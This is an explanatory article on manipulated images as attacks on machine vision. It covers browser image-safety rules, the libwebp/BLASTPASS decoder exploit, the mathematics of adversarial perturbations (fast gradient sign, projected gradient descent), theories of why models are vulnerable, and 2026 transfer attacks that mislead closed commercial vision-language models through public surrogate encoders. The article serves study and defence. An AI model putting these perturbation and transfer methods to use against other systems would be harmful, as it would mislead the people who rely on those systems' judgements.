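# Manipulated images as an attack on machine vision

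## Why did browsers and operating systems treat pictures as safe?

A manipulated image is a picture that someone has altered so that a program misinterprets it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The alteration may be a change in pixel values too faint for a person to notice, a printed pattern in front of a camera, or a line of writing that an AI assistant follows as if its user had typed it. Content filters, face recognition, driver assistance and assistants that read screenshots all depend on programs that interpret pictures. Manipulated images need no flaw in the software that opens them, unlike most of the pictures that security specialists used to consider dangerous.

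The older way of thinking separates programs from data. An operating system runs programs, which can delete files or send mail, but it opens a photograph in a viewer, which displays coloured dots on a screen. The person looking at the photograph decides what happens next. Web browsers needed a sharper version of this separation because almost every web page contains both scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs, and images, which the browser displays.

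### Active and passive content

Browser makers had to write the division down when they dealt with mixed content, where a page arrives over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's transfer protocol, but some of its parts arrive over plain HTTP. Anyone who controls the network, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can replace those parts. The rules for this case come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Braun's *What is mixed content* dates the first working draft to July 2014.

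W3C's *Mixed Content* (2016) required browsers to return a network error when a page made an insecure request for a script, but let them allow insecure requests for images. It called scripts "blockable" and images "optionally-blockable"; browser engineers also called them active and passive content. The reasoning was that a hostile script can take over the whole page, reading what the user types and changing what the user sees, while a hostile image can change only what appears in the image. Mozilla's *Firefox will upgrade more Mixed Content in Version 127* explains the old view in the same way, saying that a network attacker who changed a picture would not gain full control over the document.

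For security purposes, engineers treated a file as a picture if the browser would not run code from it. SVG, for example, is a format that describes a drawing in text, and an SVG file can contain scripts. The 2016 rules still counted it as an image when a page loaded it as one, because browsers do not run its scripts when it is loaded that way.

W3C described images as "less catastrophically dangerous than other resource types", but never called them safe. It gave the example of an attacker who swaps the icons for "Delete email" and "Reply". W3C's *Mixed Content* (2023) adds a fabricated stock chart and a button with a changed label. It also lists the setting of a cookie, but that harm comes from the network response that carries the picture, not from what the picture shows. In every example that depends on the image's content, the harm occurs because the image misleads a person, such as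 someone who believes the chart and makes a bad trade.

Convenience was also an important reason for the lenient treatment. A type of content qualified as optionally-blockable when blocking it would break too many existing websites, and old pages contained many insecure images. Browsers did block responsive images, a newer kind that lets the browser pick among several sizes, even though Mozilla acknowledges that a malicious one cannot take over a page. Few sites used them yet, so blocking them caused little disruption.

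Browsers have since ended the exception for ordinary images. From version 127, Firefox rewrites insecure requests for images, audio and video to HTTPS, and does not load the file if the server doesn't offer it over HTTPS. According to Braun, Chrome has done the same since version 86 and Safari since version 18. When Mozilla announced the change, 93% of Firefox's requests already used HTTPS, so most users probably noticed nothing.

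This stops the man in the café, but it does nothing about a picture that was already malicious when the server sent it. W3C's *Mixed Content* (2015) states that the rules protect against someone who replaces content in transit, but not against a compromised server that sends corrupted files. An attacker does not even need to compromise the server. He can upload a malicious picture to a forum, a marketplace or a chat, where the server stores it, and HTTPS then guarantees that every visitor receives exactly the bytes he chose.

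### When a picture breaks its decoder

Security engineers knew that pictures could also harm a computer directly. Most picture files hold compressed data, which a program called a decoder expands into pixels. Many decoders are written in C, a language that leaves it to the programmer to keep data inside the memory reserved for it. A malformed file can make a decoder that lacks proper checks write outside that memory.

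The best-known recent case became public in September 2023. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it while checking the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) reports an attack that delivered Pegasus, spyware made by the surveillance firm NSO Group, through malicious images attached to an iMessage. The attack worked against the then-latest version of iOS, and the owner did not have to tap or open anything.

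On 7 September, Apple released a fix for a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-41064. Five days later, Google fixed a flaw in Chrome, listed as CVE-2023-4863. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) confirms from samples of the attack that the two were the same flaw. It was in libwebp, Google's library for decoding WebP images, whose code Apple's software also used.

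Geiger and Lesiński's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* explains that a malformed file made the WebP library write data beyond the end of its reserved memory. An attacker who can overwrite the neighbouring memory may eventually get the machine to run their own code. The library checked the file for consistency only after writing the data. Virtually every application that handled WebP images used this library, including browsers, email clients and chat apps. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* points out that Google's automated testing had covered this part of the code extensively and still missed the flaw.

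Engineers can cure this sort of danger, most obviously by repairing the decoder. Apple and Google got the repair to billions of users within days, according to Isosceles, which is about as well as patching ever goes. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and crash logs that Beer later obtained indicate that attackers were still using the same flaw against phones in November 2023, two months after the fix.

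Since there will be other flaws that nobody has found yet, engineers also try to limit what a broken decoder can do. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege. A decoder written in C that handles strangers' pictures already combines the first two, so it must run with low privilege. In practice, that means running it in a sandbox, a separate process that the operating system bars from most of the machine. Apple was sandboxing the handling of incoming messages well before 2023. Beer found that the BLASTPASS images took effect inside that sandbox, and thinks the attack very likely included a second exploit to escape it. In Beer's assessment, isolation forces the attacker to find more flaws but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount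 of code that a stranger's file can reach.

Another defense is re-encoding, in which a service decodes the uploaded picture to pixels, discards the original file, and writes a new file from the pixels alone. This removes malformed structures and hidden attachments, because the service's own software builds the new file. The Chromium project calls this "defanging" an input. Security vendors sell a broader version, for documents as well as pictures, under the name content disarm and reconstruction. Belkind (2023) argues for extracting the benign content from every file instead of trusting any original, because the best antivirus product in a recent test detected only 96.3% of malicious files. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide for web developers, makes the stronger claim that rewriting an image "destroys any kind of malicious content injected in an image".

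Re-encoding a picture does not fully protect a service, even against ordinary malware, because the service must first decode the picture, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in the decoder at that step. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* describes a group of flaws, which the security firm worked on in 2026, in the decoders for the HEIF and AVIF formats. The tools that websites use to process uploads rely on those decoders. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) recount how they used one such flaw on OpenAI's forum, together with a mistake in the company's sign-in system, to reach its internal code. Hacktron expects more flaws of this kind and recommends the familiar remedies of updating software, switching off formats that the service does not need, and decoding the rest inside sandboxes that the service discards after use.

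All of these measures aim to make a picture decode safely, which is enough if it is only shown on a screen. But a learned vision system takes the decoded pixels as its input, and re-encoding still passes on pixels that an attacker may have altered.

### From file to decision

In an invented example, a seller uploads a photograph of a small carved figure to an online marketplace that forbids the sale of ivory. A vision model does the first check, and no employee looks at the photograph. The photograph goes through six stages.

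The picture begins as a file, perhaps a few megabytes of compressed data with a header that gives the format and dimensions. At this stage, the marketplace can check that the file really is a JPEG, that it is not absurdly large, and that it decodes without an error.

The decoder then turns the file into pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 12 million pixels, or 36 million numbers.

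Most models cannot take in so many numbers and need an input of a fixed or limited size, so the system shrinks the picture. An image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a list of categories, might work on a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. That is 150,528 numbers, or about one for every 240 in the original. Engineers call this step, along with any cropping and conversion, preprocessing. It can be a weakness in its own right, because the model gets a different picture from the one a person would see.

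The array of numbers now enters a neural network, which multiplies them by stored values called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. It repeats this through many layers. During training, a computer adjusted the weights repeatedly until the outputs matched the labels on a large collection of example pictures, without anyone writing a rule for recognising ivory.

Out of the last layer comes one raw score for each category. A standard formula, the softmax, turns raw scores z into shares that add up to one:

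p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the raw scores are 4.0 for ivory, 3.0 for resin and 0 for wood, the formula gives ivory 72%, resin 27% and wood 1%.

An ordinary line of code then makes the decision. It holds the listing for human review if ivory gets more than 50%, and publishes it otherwise. Suppose the seller has altered the photograph so that the raw score for ivory falls to 3.4 and the score for resin rises to 3.6. Ivory drops to 44%, and the listing goes live. The file is a valid JPEG, and the decoder worked correctly. The format checks would have passed both the original and the altered picture, because none of them measures the gap between the two scores.

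With learned vision, a valid file that passes every format check can still cause the wrong decision, and the kind of remedy that worked for libwebp is no longer available. A file format has a specification that defines what the decoder should do with any given file, so when a decoder does something else, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. No specification defines which grids of 150,528 numbers show ivory, so when a model gets one wrong, there may be no faulty line to correct. Each number can take 256 values, which makes the count of possible grids more than 362,000 digits long, and training covers only a minute fraction of them.

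The attack also no longer depends on deceiving a person. W3C's fabricated stock chart could do harm only if someone believed it, but the marketplace program publishes the listing before anyone has looked at it.

A content filter is one of the simpler systems of this kind. Many newer ones rely on an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the picture's content. The encoder is trained so that pictures of similar things get embeddings that are close together, and a search engine can use the distances between embeddings to find similar pictures. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. The encoder's output commonly goes into a language model along with the user's question. A VLM asked whether the carving is ivory outputs a sentence instead of a percentage, but the sentence still depends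 on numbers computed from the pixels.

Such a model is an agent if it can also act, by clicking, sending messages or steering a machine. An agent that managed the seller's account could publish the listing, answer buyers and arrange the shipping. If it misread a picture, the mistake would affect everything it did based on that reading.

Using manipulated images to attack machine vision is different from poisoning training images, which corrupts a model while it is still learning, and from faking images to deceive people.

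### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of finding a harmful alteration depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal values, including its weights, and can calculate how changing any pixel would change any score. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to it. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the answers.

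Black-box access varies a lot. Some services return a score for every category, so an attacker can see whether the last alteration helped even slightly. The seller in the marketplace learns only whether the listing appeared, and too many attempts might get the account closed. An experiment with white-box access can show how badly a model may fail in the worst case, but on its own it is poor evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial product.

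Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends heavily on that goal. If a researcher alters 100 pictures and the model gets 90 of them wrong, but gives the particular wrong answer the researcher wanted in only 20, the success rate is 90% if the goal was any error and 20% if the goal was that answer. The rate also changes if the researcher leaves out pictures that the model got wrong before they were altered. Two rates are comparable only when the goal, the attacker's access and the choice of pictures match, and in published work they often don't.

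## How can a change too small to notice alter what a model recognises?

The seller in the marketplace example had to lower the raw score for ivory by 0.6 and raise the score for resin by the same amount. An attacker who has the network's weights can find the right changes to the image's 150,528 numbers with the same calculation that trains a neural network, whereas guessing at random would be hopeless.

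### The discovery

People attacked learned classifiers before image models became widespread. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter. Those filters were linear, meaning they added up points for each word.

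In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they posted openly in 2017. Their method follows the gradient, which lists how much a slight rise in each input value would change the classifier's score. In a demonstration, they altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7". They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, or about six levels per pixel, and the result looked only faintly like a 7. Their main experiment dealt with malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear classifier. Against the neural networks, the search stalled at first because the gradients were so close to zero, which made the networks seem much more robust than they were. Steering the search towards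 the features of harmless files allowed it to continue.

Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

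Random noise was far less effective. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made one small digit-reading network misread every training picture, while random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, made it misread only 5% of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit.

The best-known example came a year later, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda so that the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. They changed each pixel value by about one step on the 8-bit scale. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change was slightly smaller than one step, so an ordinary PNG file at that depth could not store it exactly.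 The experiment showed a weakness in the network but did not yet produce a picture that someone could upload.

### The attack as a calculation

The change that an attacker adds to the pixel values is called a perturbation, written δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

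Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the share the network gives to the correct category. In the marketplace example, ivory's share fell from 72% to 44%, so the loss rose from 0.33 to 0.81. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the most any pixel value may change. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight steps in either direction. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

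Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce it while the pictures stay fixed. The attacker uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it. One backward pass through the network computes how the loss changes with each of the 150,528 pixel values.

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

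x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇_x L stands for the list of slopes. The method uses only the sign of each slope, regardless of its steepness. It raises a pixel value by ε if raising it increases the loss, and lowers it by ε if lowering it increases the loss. Because the limit applies to each value separately, changing one value by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another.

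Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, each of size α:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)))

After each step, the projection Π pulls any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. The attacker then computes the slopes again, since they may have changed. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at different perturbations, but with very similar losses. The researchers concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than this method, though they could not rule out rare, more harmful perturbations that the searches missed.

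### Why tiny changes add up

A linear scorer shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, and adds up the results. Every weight has size 0.01, but some are positive and some negative. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 1/255. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but they all push in the same direction:

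150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If this were the raw score for ivory, it would drop from 4.0 to −1.9, and ivory's share would fall from 72% to below 1%.

Now suppose that each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The noise would move ivory's share by about 0.3 percentage points. The deliberate perturbation is 388 times as strong, even though both change every pixel value by the same amount. A model's resistance to noise is therefore poor evidence that it can resist an attack.

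In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input value, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a model doesn't need to be complicated to be vulnerable. They trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and the one-step attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But a large number of inputs is not enough to make a model vulnerable. A scorer that computes a picture's average brightness also uses 150,528 values, but each weight is 1/150,528, so moving every value by 1/255 moves the score by 1/255. The attack works when the weights together are large compared with the gap between the categories' scores.

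Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linear behaviour makes them vulnerable in the same way as linear models. The one-step attack made one of their digit networks misread 89.4% of pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, also misread 55.4% of the pictures, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. It coped poorly with ordinary variation between pictures, so it was hardly a practical alternative.

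### Where the linear picture stops

Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible pictures divides into regions and the network behaves exactly like a linear scorer within each one, with weights that change from region to region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a straight line through this space crosses from one region into another. It found that a picture and its adversarial version lay in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same region if the linear explanation were strictly true. The direction of the one-step attack also crossed more boundaries than random directions did.

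According to the paper, this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation, which seems right for the strict version of that explanation. But the one-step attack can still work across many regions if most of the slopes keep their signs along the way, and whether they do depends on the distance. Mądry and colleagues found that harmful perturbations resembled the original gradient less as the budget grew, and some even pointed partly against it. The linear example explains how tiny changes can add up, but it's a poor guide to which perturbation will do the most damage to a deep network.

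Other researchers have tried to explain adversarial examples through the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. In a ball with 150,528 dimensions, more than 99.9999% of the volume lies within the outermost 0.01% of the radius, so almost every point is close to the edge. If something similar holds for the pictures that a model classifies correctly, nearly all of them are close to a picture that it gets wrong. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on noisy pictures.

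The geometry could explain why a small change to a picture is always enough to cause a mistake. It explains less well why the same altered picture often misleads several networks, including ones trained on different photographs, because nothing in the geometry requires two networks to make mistakes on the same pictures.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks may be responding to faint but real patterns in photographs, which help to identify what the photographs show but mean nothing to a person. Training rewards a network for correct answers, whatever patterns it uses to get them, so the network learns these faint patterns along with ears and tails.

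They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over pictures. The feature is robust if it still agrees on average when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

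A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps a model classify ordinary photographs correctly, but a small perturbation can make it count against the correct answer.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took each picture, say of a dog, picked another category at random, say cat, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. Then they labelled it "cat". A person looking through the finished set would have seen dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

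If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. The new network must have learned what cats look like from the perturbations, since the visible content of the pictures was no help.

Goh, in a response to the paper, found that traces of ordinary, visible features in the perturbations could account for a small part of the accuracy. That explanation is harder to apply to a second version of the experiment, in which the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was relabelled as a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call every normal dog a cat and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

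Nakkiran raised a different problem by constructing adversarial examples that mislead one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on these examples did badly on normal photographs, which suggests that the examples exploit quirks of a single network instead of patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability, and that a network will stay vulnerable as long as it relies on them.

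### Recent tests of the explanation

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar results, although the fixed-rule version scored about ten points lower. The table gives accuracy on normal photographs, including Ilyas and colleagues' results on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

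| Training pictures | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

They also confirmed Nakkiran's finding. When they made the perturbations specific to one network, the new network's accuracy fell to 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, so it had learned essentially nothing.

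Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested the altered pictures on those. With a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful adversarial examples barely affected the other four networks. With a budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did. The smallest perturbations therefore often exploit the quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly change patterns that all the networks use. Small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes often undid the attacks that relied on one network's quirks. In a set of pictures built to be network-specific, the attacked network recognised about 86% correctly again after these changes, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time. This evidence comes from small pictures, and Crawford and colleagues expect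 the two kinds to blend into each other.

The 2026 replication appears to weaken one part of the original evidence. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set from which they tried to remove the non-robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, such a network got 42.2% of pictures right under attack with a budget of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that the non-robust features had come back, so removing them from a set of pictures is harder than it seemed.

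The experiment also works on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label version on five collections. Networks that learned only from the perturbations reached 59% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on pneumonia images, where guessing gives 50%. They didn't use the fixed-rule version, so leakage may have contributed a little. They also tested networks on images degraded by blurring, noise, compression and other changes. On the tissue images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while the accuracy of a network trained to resist perturbations fell from 76% to 46%.

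This bears on whether the hidden patterns are real aspects of the world or artefacts, a question that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses. A pattern that stops working when a picture is slightly blurred may well be a real property of the photographs but weak evidence about the tissue.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes models' vulnerability to small changes to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has room for, so the features overlap and interfere. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that, in a simplified setting where a model learns to reproduce its input, training against attacks makes the model drop its non-robust features because they add the most error under attack, and that the remaining features then overlap less. The argument is theoretical, but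 it suggests that superposition and non-robust features may be compatible explanations.

The older explanations are also largely compatible. Near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, and non-robust features explain why different networks respond to the same changes. The evidence for non-robust features is the strongest, because the relabelling experiment could easily have failed and other groups have repeated it. But non-robust features don't explain the network-specific examples, so no single explanation accounts for every case.

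### Do the same perturbations affect people?

If the hidden patterns are real properties of photographs, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They added a stage to each of ten networks to blur the picture roughly as the human eye does, then built perturbations that misled all ten at once. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is large enough to notice on a screen. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

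To test whether the participants did worse only because the pictures were of lower quality, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This keeps the amount of change the same but breaks its fit with the picture. The flipped versions altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one, as were 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted answer more often than chance.

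Veerabadran and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a larger study in *Nature Communications*. Its first experiment has the same numbers of participants and the same limit on perturbation size as the 2018 study, so it probably reports the same data rather than an independent replication. In that experiment, people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the real perturbation than with the flipped control. Another 50 people, who did the cat and dog task without a time limit, also made more errors with the real perturbation, 13.5% against 8.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the perturbation may simply have hidden some useful details.

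Their later experiments avoid this problem. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had perturbed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. They asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which looked more like a truck in others. The pair stayed the same, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner version could not explain answers that changed with the question.

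With a budget of two steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 16 steps, the effect on people was about 5 to 7 percentage points. This effect is statistically reliable but very small, and it appeared only because the design gave people little else on which to base their choice. When participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy this way, but they did not test it.

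Other studies used much more conspicuous images and reached conflicting conclusions. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict which label a machine had given. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weak, varied widely across people and images, and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Some participants probably made educated guesses from features such as colour. This criticism predates the side-by-side experiments and does not directly apply to them, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from forced-choice results.

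### Why ε is convenient, and why it misleads

Nearly all of these experiments keep perturbations small by limiting the change to each pixel value to a single number, ε. Anyone can check this limit by comparing two pictures value by value, and the attacker can enforce it by cutting off any excess. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes finer than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, which gives ε a natural minimum.

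However, ε doesn't measure what people see. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that small changes can stand out more in dark areas. The arrangement of the changes also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations with mirror-image copies that had the same ε, and found that the original arrangement made the pictures look more distorted.

The measure can also give a high value to a change that nobody will notice. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel, for example, may change some values by 200 steps. The same ε can also be more visible in one collection of images than in another. A change of 0.25, or about 64 steps, leaves handwritten digits readable because each pixel is little more than ink or no ink, but half that change is easy to see in a photograph. Mądry and colleagues described developing better measures of visual similarity as an important task for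 future research.

An attacker does not always need to hide the change. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example is by definition an input designed to cause a mistake, and need not be invisible. The ivory seller only has to get past a model, so he can use a perturbation that anyone would notice, as long as buyers can still recognise the carving.

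## Do altered pictures fool commercial models whose inner workings are secret?

The attacks described so far need the network's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep the weights of their main commercial models secret. An outsider can still attack such a model by sending it many slightly different pictures and learning from its answers, or by altering a picture until it misleads a model whose weights are public and then trying it on the secret one. In 2026, researchers used the second approach to mislead models from all four companies. Their success rates depended heavily on the method and on what they counted as success.

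### Queries and surrogates

If a service returns a score for every category, an attacker can estimate the gradient without the weights. The attacker changes one pixel value slightly, resubmits the picture and sees how much the score changes. Repeating this for every value would take 150,528 submissions for a single step, so practical methods change many values at once and accept a rougher estimate. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually make it more like the picture they want to use, checking after each change that the model still gets it wrong. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists established methods of both kinds, including Square Attack, which uses scores, and Boundary Attack, which needs only labels.

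Both kinds require sending the service a long series of nearly identical pictures, which costs money and may attract attention, so neither suits the ivory seller well.

The other way relies on transfer, the tendency of a picture that misleads one model to mislead others. The attacker alters the picture to mislead a surrogate, a public model whose weights he has, and sends only the finished picture to the target. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow described black-box attacks of this kind, and Liu and colleagues proposed using several surrogates at once. A change that misleads several networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, so it has a better chance of misleading a model the attacker has never seen.

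The two approaches can be combined. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture and queried a model about the rest to learn which regions its answers depended on. They then used surrogates to alter the picture, concentrating the changes in those regions. Up to 97% of attacks succeeded when they queried the commercial target itself, and up to 93% when they queried only a public model before the attack. These are best cases rather than averages, but they suggest that access to the target adds fairly little.

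### Why public encoders make good surrogates

An attacker can try to mislead a vision-language model by targeting its image encoder rather than the much larger language model behind it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many of these models use an existing encoder such as CLIP. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It was trained on captioned pictures, and it places the embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption close together.

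The attacker picks a source picture x, which people will see, and a target t, which he wants the model to perceive. He then looks for a small perturbation δ that brings the source's embedding close to the target's in several public encoders f_k:

maximise Σ_k sim(f_k(x + δ), f_k(t)) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, sim(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|). For the short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. The attack uses the same kind of search as projected gradient descent, but the quantity it increases is this similarity. It needs no list of categories, and with CLIP the target can be a phrase as well as a picture.

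The attack transfers if the secret encoder arranges pictures in much the same way as the public ones. Nie and colleagues looked for such similarity in models that they could open, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They fed the same 1,000 pictures to two models and put each model's outputs in a table, X or Y, with one row per picture and every column shifted to average zero:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

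Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the pictures identically, apart from a rotation and a change of scale, and falls towards 0 as the arrangements become unrelated. Nie and colleagues found that a CLIP surrogate was often most similar to a target model slightly before the final layer. Earlier attacks had used only the final layer, while theirs uses several late layers. It succeeded 77.1% of the time against ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for an earlier attack with the same surrogates. They changed other parts of the method too, so the choice of layers explains only some of the gain.

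Nobody outside the companies can measure CKA on the secret encoders, so the evidence that they resemble CLIP is mostly that attacks made with CLIP work on them. The appearance of the perturbations is another hint. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, started from random noise and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible in the noise, along with fragments of the words. Given this image, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The perturbation apparently contained a faint picture of the target, which any competent vision model might detect.

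### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, used old techniques rather than trying to invent a stronger attack. They combined the 2016 idea of several surrogates with projected gradient descent, and asked what harm an attacker could do this way now that people rely on AI models to check facts and compare products.

The threat model has three parties. The model receives a picture and a question and gives an answer. The adversary controls the picture and sometimes the question, and knows nothing about the model's weights or architecture but has full access to some public encoders. The observer is whoever sees the exchange and relies on it, such as someone reading a fact-check on social media. In most of the cases studied, the attack succeeds if the answer serves the adversary and the observer sees nothing wrong with the picture.

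In such an exchange, the model answers honestly and breaks no rule, but it perceives a different picture from the one the observer sees. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering", because the adversary's claim reaches the observer as the judgement of a trusted system. Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, since the adversary relies on the model's honest answers.

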